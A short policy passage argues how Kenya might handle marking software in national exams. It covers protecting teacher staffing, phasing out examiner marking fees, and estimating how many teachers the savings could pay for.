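Kenya's 2025 draft exam law kept human examiners, but such a law can't stop a finance ministry from treating marking software as a reason to employ fewer teachers. The education ministry could rule that software never counts in the formula for staffing schools. It could also publish the number of teaching posts in each district before and after schools get the software.

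Protecting marking fees is harder to defend. Exams are held for the candidates' benefit, and a board shouldn't pay people to do work that software has been shown to do as well. The board should give examiners enough warning to plan for the lost income, and pay them what it already owes before it spends money on the software that will replace them.

Governments may promise to spend the savings on hiring teachers. In the exam board example, using software to mark a million scripts and people to review a quarter of them saves $155,000. At an assumed salary of $4,000 a year, that would pay for about 39 teachers. Kenya is short of more than 100,000 teachers, according to Eastleigh Voice.
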